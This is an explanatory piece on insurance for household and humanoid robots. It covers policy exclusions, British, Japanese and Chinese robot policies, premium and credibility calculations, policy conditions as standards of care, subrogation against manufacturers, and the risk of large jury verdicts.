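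Insurance doesn't avoid the question of reasonable care, because an owner's liability cover usually pays only if the owner was negligent. If a robot scalds a visitor even though its owner took every sensible precaution, the cover would normally pay the visitor nothing, and the visitor would have to claim against the manufacturer.

Home liability policies in Britain and the United States also generally exclude injuries to family members who live with the policyholder. In the pan case, the toddler would probably get nothing from the parents' insurer, even if a jury put 70% of the fault on a parent. An older resident scalded by a relative's robot could be in the same position.

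American home policies also usually exclude motor vehicles, and often define them as self-propelled land vehicles, which might include a robot on wheels. But a common exception for unregistered vehicles used to service the home should protect most owners.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly, mainly from business policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of management and professional liability cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that generates a robot's movements counts as generative AI under these exclusions.

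Hill says such exclusions are still relatively uncommon. But they could hurt a family indirectly. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* points out that a business policy with an AI exclusion may not cover a robot accident at all, and a start-up without insurance may be unable to pay a judgment.

The cause of an accident can also determine which policy pays. Yoav Levy, interviewed in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026), observes that hacking, faulty software and a wrong setting can all lead to the same damage. His company, Upstream, sells monitoring that would distinguish these causes, but his point is sound. Hill describes a property policy that excludes cyberattacks and a cyber policy that excludes property damage. If a hacker made a household agent open the taps, a family with both policies might be unable to collect under either.

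### The policies on sale

In October 2026 the insurer Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux launched a policy for humanoid robots in British homes. Simms (2026) reports in *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover* that the policy covers theft of the robot, damage to it, sudden damage it does to the home or belongings, and personal liability if it injures someone. The word "sudden" probably excludes gradual damage, such as a robot's wheels wearing a groove in a wooden floor. The policy also provides emergency recovery or safe disablement after a malfunction.

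Adrian Flux sells Tokio Marine HCC's humanoid robot coverage as part of its home insurance. The companies call it the first British household policy of its kind, according to O'Hanlon's *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (2026). Beinsure expects domestic humanoids to reach British homes only from 2027 (*Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance*, 2026), so the insurer had to price the policy before it had any claims to learn from.

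In Japan, Tokio Marine & Nichido's cover for AI-controlled robots is for businesses (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*). It starts in November and is priced about 20% above conventional industrial cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). The policy pays for repairs, for injuries and damage to other people's property, and for replacement workers or a substitute robot. A care home might value the replacements as much as the liability cover, because its residents still need baths while the robot is being repaired.

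Chinese insurers started earlier. Ping An, CPIC and PICC all introduced robot cover from September 2025 (An, 2025, *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*). By January 2026, Ping An had added a policy for leased robots, which *Ping An P&C launches the first insurance policy* (Asia Insurance Review, 2026) describes as China's first.

The full terms of two Chinese policies show how narrow robot insurance can be. The online insurer ZhongAn (众安在线财产保险) covers home-cleaning and companion robots in its *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), although the terms appear to be written for organisations. The policy covers only loss of or damage to the robot itself, up to a sum agreed in advance. ZhongAn still pays if the loss results from an operator's ordinary carelessness, but not if it results from gross negligence, a design defect or a cyberattack.

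CPIC's terms for the city of Ningbo (中国太平洋财产保险, *人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）条款*, 2025) also pay for damage to the robot. They exclude any compensation the policyholder owes to other people, so a rental firm insured only under these terms would have had no cover for the injury to the boy in Linyi. However, (Re)in Asia, an insurance news site, described CPIC's Ningbo product as including third-party liability, which CPIC may provide under separate terms.

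In China's first reported claim payment, the insurer PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan (about $850) on 17 April 2026 after a rental platform's robot tipped over, according to Legal Daily. Other payments followed, but most of the rental firms the newspaper interviewed did not know how to insure a robot.

The industry also has no common standard for assessing damage. In 2025, a rental firm in Hunan kept part of a customer's deposit because a robot came back with a jammed arm. The customer sued, saying the arm had jammed before the rental. The firm returned the money, partly because its evidence was incomplete. An insurer would face the same dispute if nobody recorded a robot's condition at the start of the policy.

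### Calculating a premium

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often claims will occur and how much they will cost on average, then adds its expenses. Suppose a household robot causes 0.002 claims a year, or one for every 500 robots, and the average claim costs £15,000. The expected loss is £30 per robot. If expenses and profit take 40% of the premium, the remaining 60% has to cover that loss:

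$$\text{premium} = \frac{0.002 \times £15{,}000}{1 - 0.40} = £50$$

The average can hide very different accidents. These assumed figures produce almost the same £15,000.

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Average cost | Part of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage and minor injury | 199 in 200 | £5,000 | £4,975 |
| Severe injury | 1 in 200 | £2,000,000 | £10,000 |

Two thirds of the expected loss comes from severe injuries, which happen once in 100,000 robot-years. An insurer covering 1,000 robots would see one about once a century, so it could learn almost nothing about its largest cost from its own claims.

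An insurer could respond by capping the cover. If the policy pays no more than £500,000 for any accident, the average claim falls to about £7,500 and the premium to about £25. This saves the owner £25 a year, and the policy may seem adequate for years. But if someone is severely injured and the owner has no other money, the injured person could be £1.5 million short.

### Pricing without a claims history

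An insurer with no claims history for household robots can use claims from similar risks: washing machines for floods, dogs for injuries to visitors, and industrial robots for repairs. Tokio Marine & Nichido's 20% surcharge on industrial cover suggests that it made some use of this approach.

As claims arrive, the insurer combines them with the borrowed rate. A standard method gives its own experience a weight of

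$$Z = \frac{n}{n + k}$$

where *n* is the number of robot-years it has insured and *k* is the number at which it would trust its own data and the borrowed rate equally.

Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 robots for a year and expects two claims but gets five. Its own rate is 0.005 claims per robot-year, against a borrowed rate of 0.002. Even if the borrowed rate were right, chance alone would produce five or more claims in about one year in 20. If *k* is 4,000, then *Z* is 0.2 and the combined rate is

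$$0.2 \times 0.005 + 0.8 \times 0.002 = 0.0026$$

The premium rises from £50 to £65. It would have risen to £125 if the insurer had relied on the five claims alone. The method assumes that next year's robots will behave like this year's, but a large software update could change their behaviour.

Updates also threaten the insurer's finances. The £50 premium is enough if accidents are mostly independent, but robots running the same software can fail together. Actuarial Post's *Insuring physical AI* warns that one bad update or cloud outage could affect thousands of devices at once, though it calls such scenarios speculative. An insurer with 10,000 robots at £50 each collects £500,000 a year. If an update caused 2% of them to have an average accident in one weekend, the insurer would owe £3 million, or six years of premiums. It could buy reinsurance, limit how many robots of one type it covers,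 or cap its total payments for a single software fault.

Insurers can also charge according to use. CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month, and the American insurer Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile while the car's Full Self-Driving software is on, PYMNTS reports. A home insurer could charge less to cover a robot that only folds laundry than one that fries food, but it would have to know which tasks the robot does.

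### Policy conditions as rules of care

An insurer can attach conditions to its cover. ZhongAn refuses to pay if somebody replaced the robot's original system, skipped the manufacturer's required maintenance, left out its security module or used the robot in circumstances clearly more dangerous than the manual describes. Its policyholders must also follow a Chinese guideline on AI ethics and safety. An insurer might set conditions like these invented ones for homes.

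| Condition | What it would help with | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Install safety updates within 14 days | Known faults, such as overheated baths | The update itself may cause the accident |
| No cooking unless an adult is in the kitchen | Burns and fires | Many people want a robot that cooks while they do something else |
| Keep the interaction log for 90 days | Disputes about the cause | The log may contain video of the family |

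Such policy conditions are far more precise than "take reasonable care". An owner can follow them and a manufacturer can build them in, for example by making the robot turn off the burner when the last adult leaves. If most insurers adopted the same condition, a court could treat it as evidence of what careful people do.

Insurers have shaped safety practice before. American fire insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment, and it later wrote many of the safety standards for household appliances. An insurer also learns about accidents in many homes, including accidents that never lead to a lawsuit, so it could base its policy conditions on better evidence than a jury has.

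A condition of cover differs from a standard of care, because an owner could satisfy the insurer and still be negligent in court. People buy liability insurance largely because they might be careless, so a policy that paid only when the owner had been careful would be almost worthless. The Chinese terms allow for this by excluding only gross negligence, which CPIC defines as conduct that fails even the ordinary standard people should and can meet.

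Both Chinese policies also require "reasonable" precautions, a vague term that precise conditions were supposed to replace. English courts read such clauses in the policyholder's favour. In *Fraser v B N Furman* (1967), the Court of Appeal held that a policyholder breaches such a clause only by being reckless, since otherwise the policy would not cover the carelessness it was meant to insure. The UK's Insurance Act 2015 also limits precise conditions. An insurer generally can't refuse a claim over a missed security update if the robot dropped an iron for reasons the update could not have affected.

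A rule about software updates may depend on what is reasonable. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets an insurer limit cover for the owner of a self-driving car who did not install an update, but only if the owner knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the update was critical to safety.

Competition could weaken the conditions too. If one insurer forbids unsupervised cooking and another allows it for £5 more a year, many owners will choose the second. Adrian Flux took the more permissive approach with an early driverless car policy, which covered user errors such as failing to update the car's software, according to Physics Today's *UK insurance company now covers driverless cars* (2016). The policy shows that an insurer can charge for carelessness instead of forbidding it.

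A policy condition that requires logs gives the insurer a reason to ask for private information about the household. ZhongAn requires usage records and operation logs with a claim, and if they are missing, it won't pay for any part of the loss it can't verify. In a home, those logs could show who was drunk, who was ill and how often a parent left the kitchen. A fair condition would limit the insurer to logs from the hour around the accident and stop it from using any others to raise the premium.

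A more basic problem is that an insurer's costs differ from the harm people suffer. If its policy excludes injuries to the owner's children, the insurer saves money when the robot prevents a kitchen fire, but not when it warns a parent about a toddler beside hot oil. Its conditions could therefore be strict about unattended pans but omit children's safety, which would make them a poor basis for a rule meant to protect the whole household.

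An insurer might find it cheapest to forbid robots from bathing older people, even when the robot is safer than an exhausted relative. That would reduce the insurer's claims, but just as many people might be scalded if relatives did the bathing instead. Courts should treat insurance conditions as evidence of which precautions are practical, but give them little weight on risks the insurer doesn't pay for.

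### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

Suppose a robot leaves a tap running and floods the kitchen, and the home insurer pays the owner £12,000 for repairs. Subrogation lets the insurer take over the owner's right to sue whoever caused the loss, up to the amount it paid. The insurer could then sue the manufacturer in the owner's name.

An insurer could bring a strict liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 for damage to a private home in Britain, though not for damage to the robot itself. A claim over a later update might have to rest on negligence, in which case a court would have to decide how much testing the update needed.

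An insurer that has compensated an injured visitor on the owner's behalf can seek a contribution from the manufacturer if the owner and the manufacturer were both at fault. The judge would then compare the owner's supervision with the manufacturer's work, and the robot's conduct would be evidence about both.

Insurers are well placed to bring these cases. A family knows about one flooded kitchen, while its insurer may know about 20 that flooded after the same update. An insurer probably wouldn't pay for thousands of test runs to pursue one £12,000 claim, but it might to pursue £240,000 of similar claims.

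Owners can spoil such a claim without realising it. Under both Chinese policies, the insurer owes nothing if the owner gives up the right to claim against the responsible party between the accident and the insurer's payment. An owner who accepted a free replacement robot in return for dropping all claims could lose the insurance money. ZhongAn also excludes losses for which the manufacturer is responsible by law or contract, so the owner would have to pursue the manufacturer alone, a task that subrogation should spare them.

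Many disputes between insurers end in settlement or private arbitration. Home insurers might therefore recover a lot of money from robot companies through subrogation before any court publishes a judgment on what a careful agent should do.

Under Britain's 2018 Act on self-driving cars, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first, without proof that anyone was careless, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. A similar rule for robots would help a visitor scalded by a household robot, because the insurer would pay the visitor before arguing with other companies about the software. But the rule works for cars because drivers are required to have insurance, and there is no such requirement for robot owners.

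### Fewer injuries, larger verdicts

Safer machines may not cost insurers less. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts. Insurers call an exceptionally large award, often one above $10 million, a "nuclear verdict."

The total cost of claims is the number of claims times the average payment. If claims fell by 81%, as injury crashes did in the comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, the average payment would have to be about 5.3 times as large to cancel the saving. That large an increase is possible if jurors are much harsher on a company than on a distracted driver. Most of the *Benavides* verdict against Tesla was punitive damages.

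One verdict does not establish a trend, and Lemonade's discount shows that at least one insurer expects automation to save it money. The two views are compatible because Lemonade mainly insures drivers against ordinary crashes, while the largest awards are likely to fall on manufacturers, fleet operators and their insurers. Allianz Partners will be exposed to such awards because it is to provide fleet and product liability cover for Waymo's launches in London and Munich, PYMNTS reports.

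A household robot that halved kitchen burns would reduce claims against careless cooks, but its manufacturer could still face a huge award if the robot ignored a child who was then burned. The risk of such an award is smaller in Britain, where judges decide nearly all injury claims and punitive damages are rare.

An American family might win a large verdict against a company that cannot pay it. According to PYMNTS, 38 states regulate liability cover for self-driving vehicles, and the required minimum ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. No state appears to require similar cover for a household robot that runs baths.
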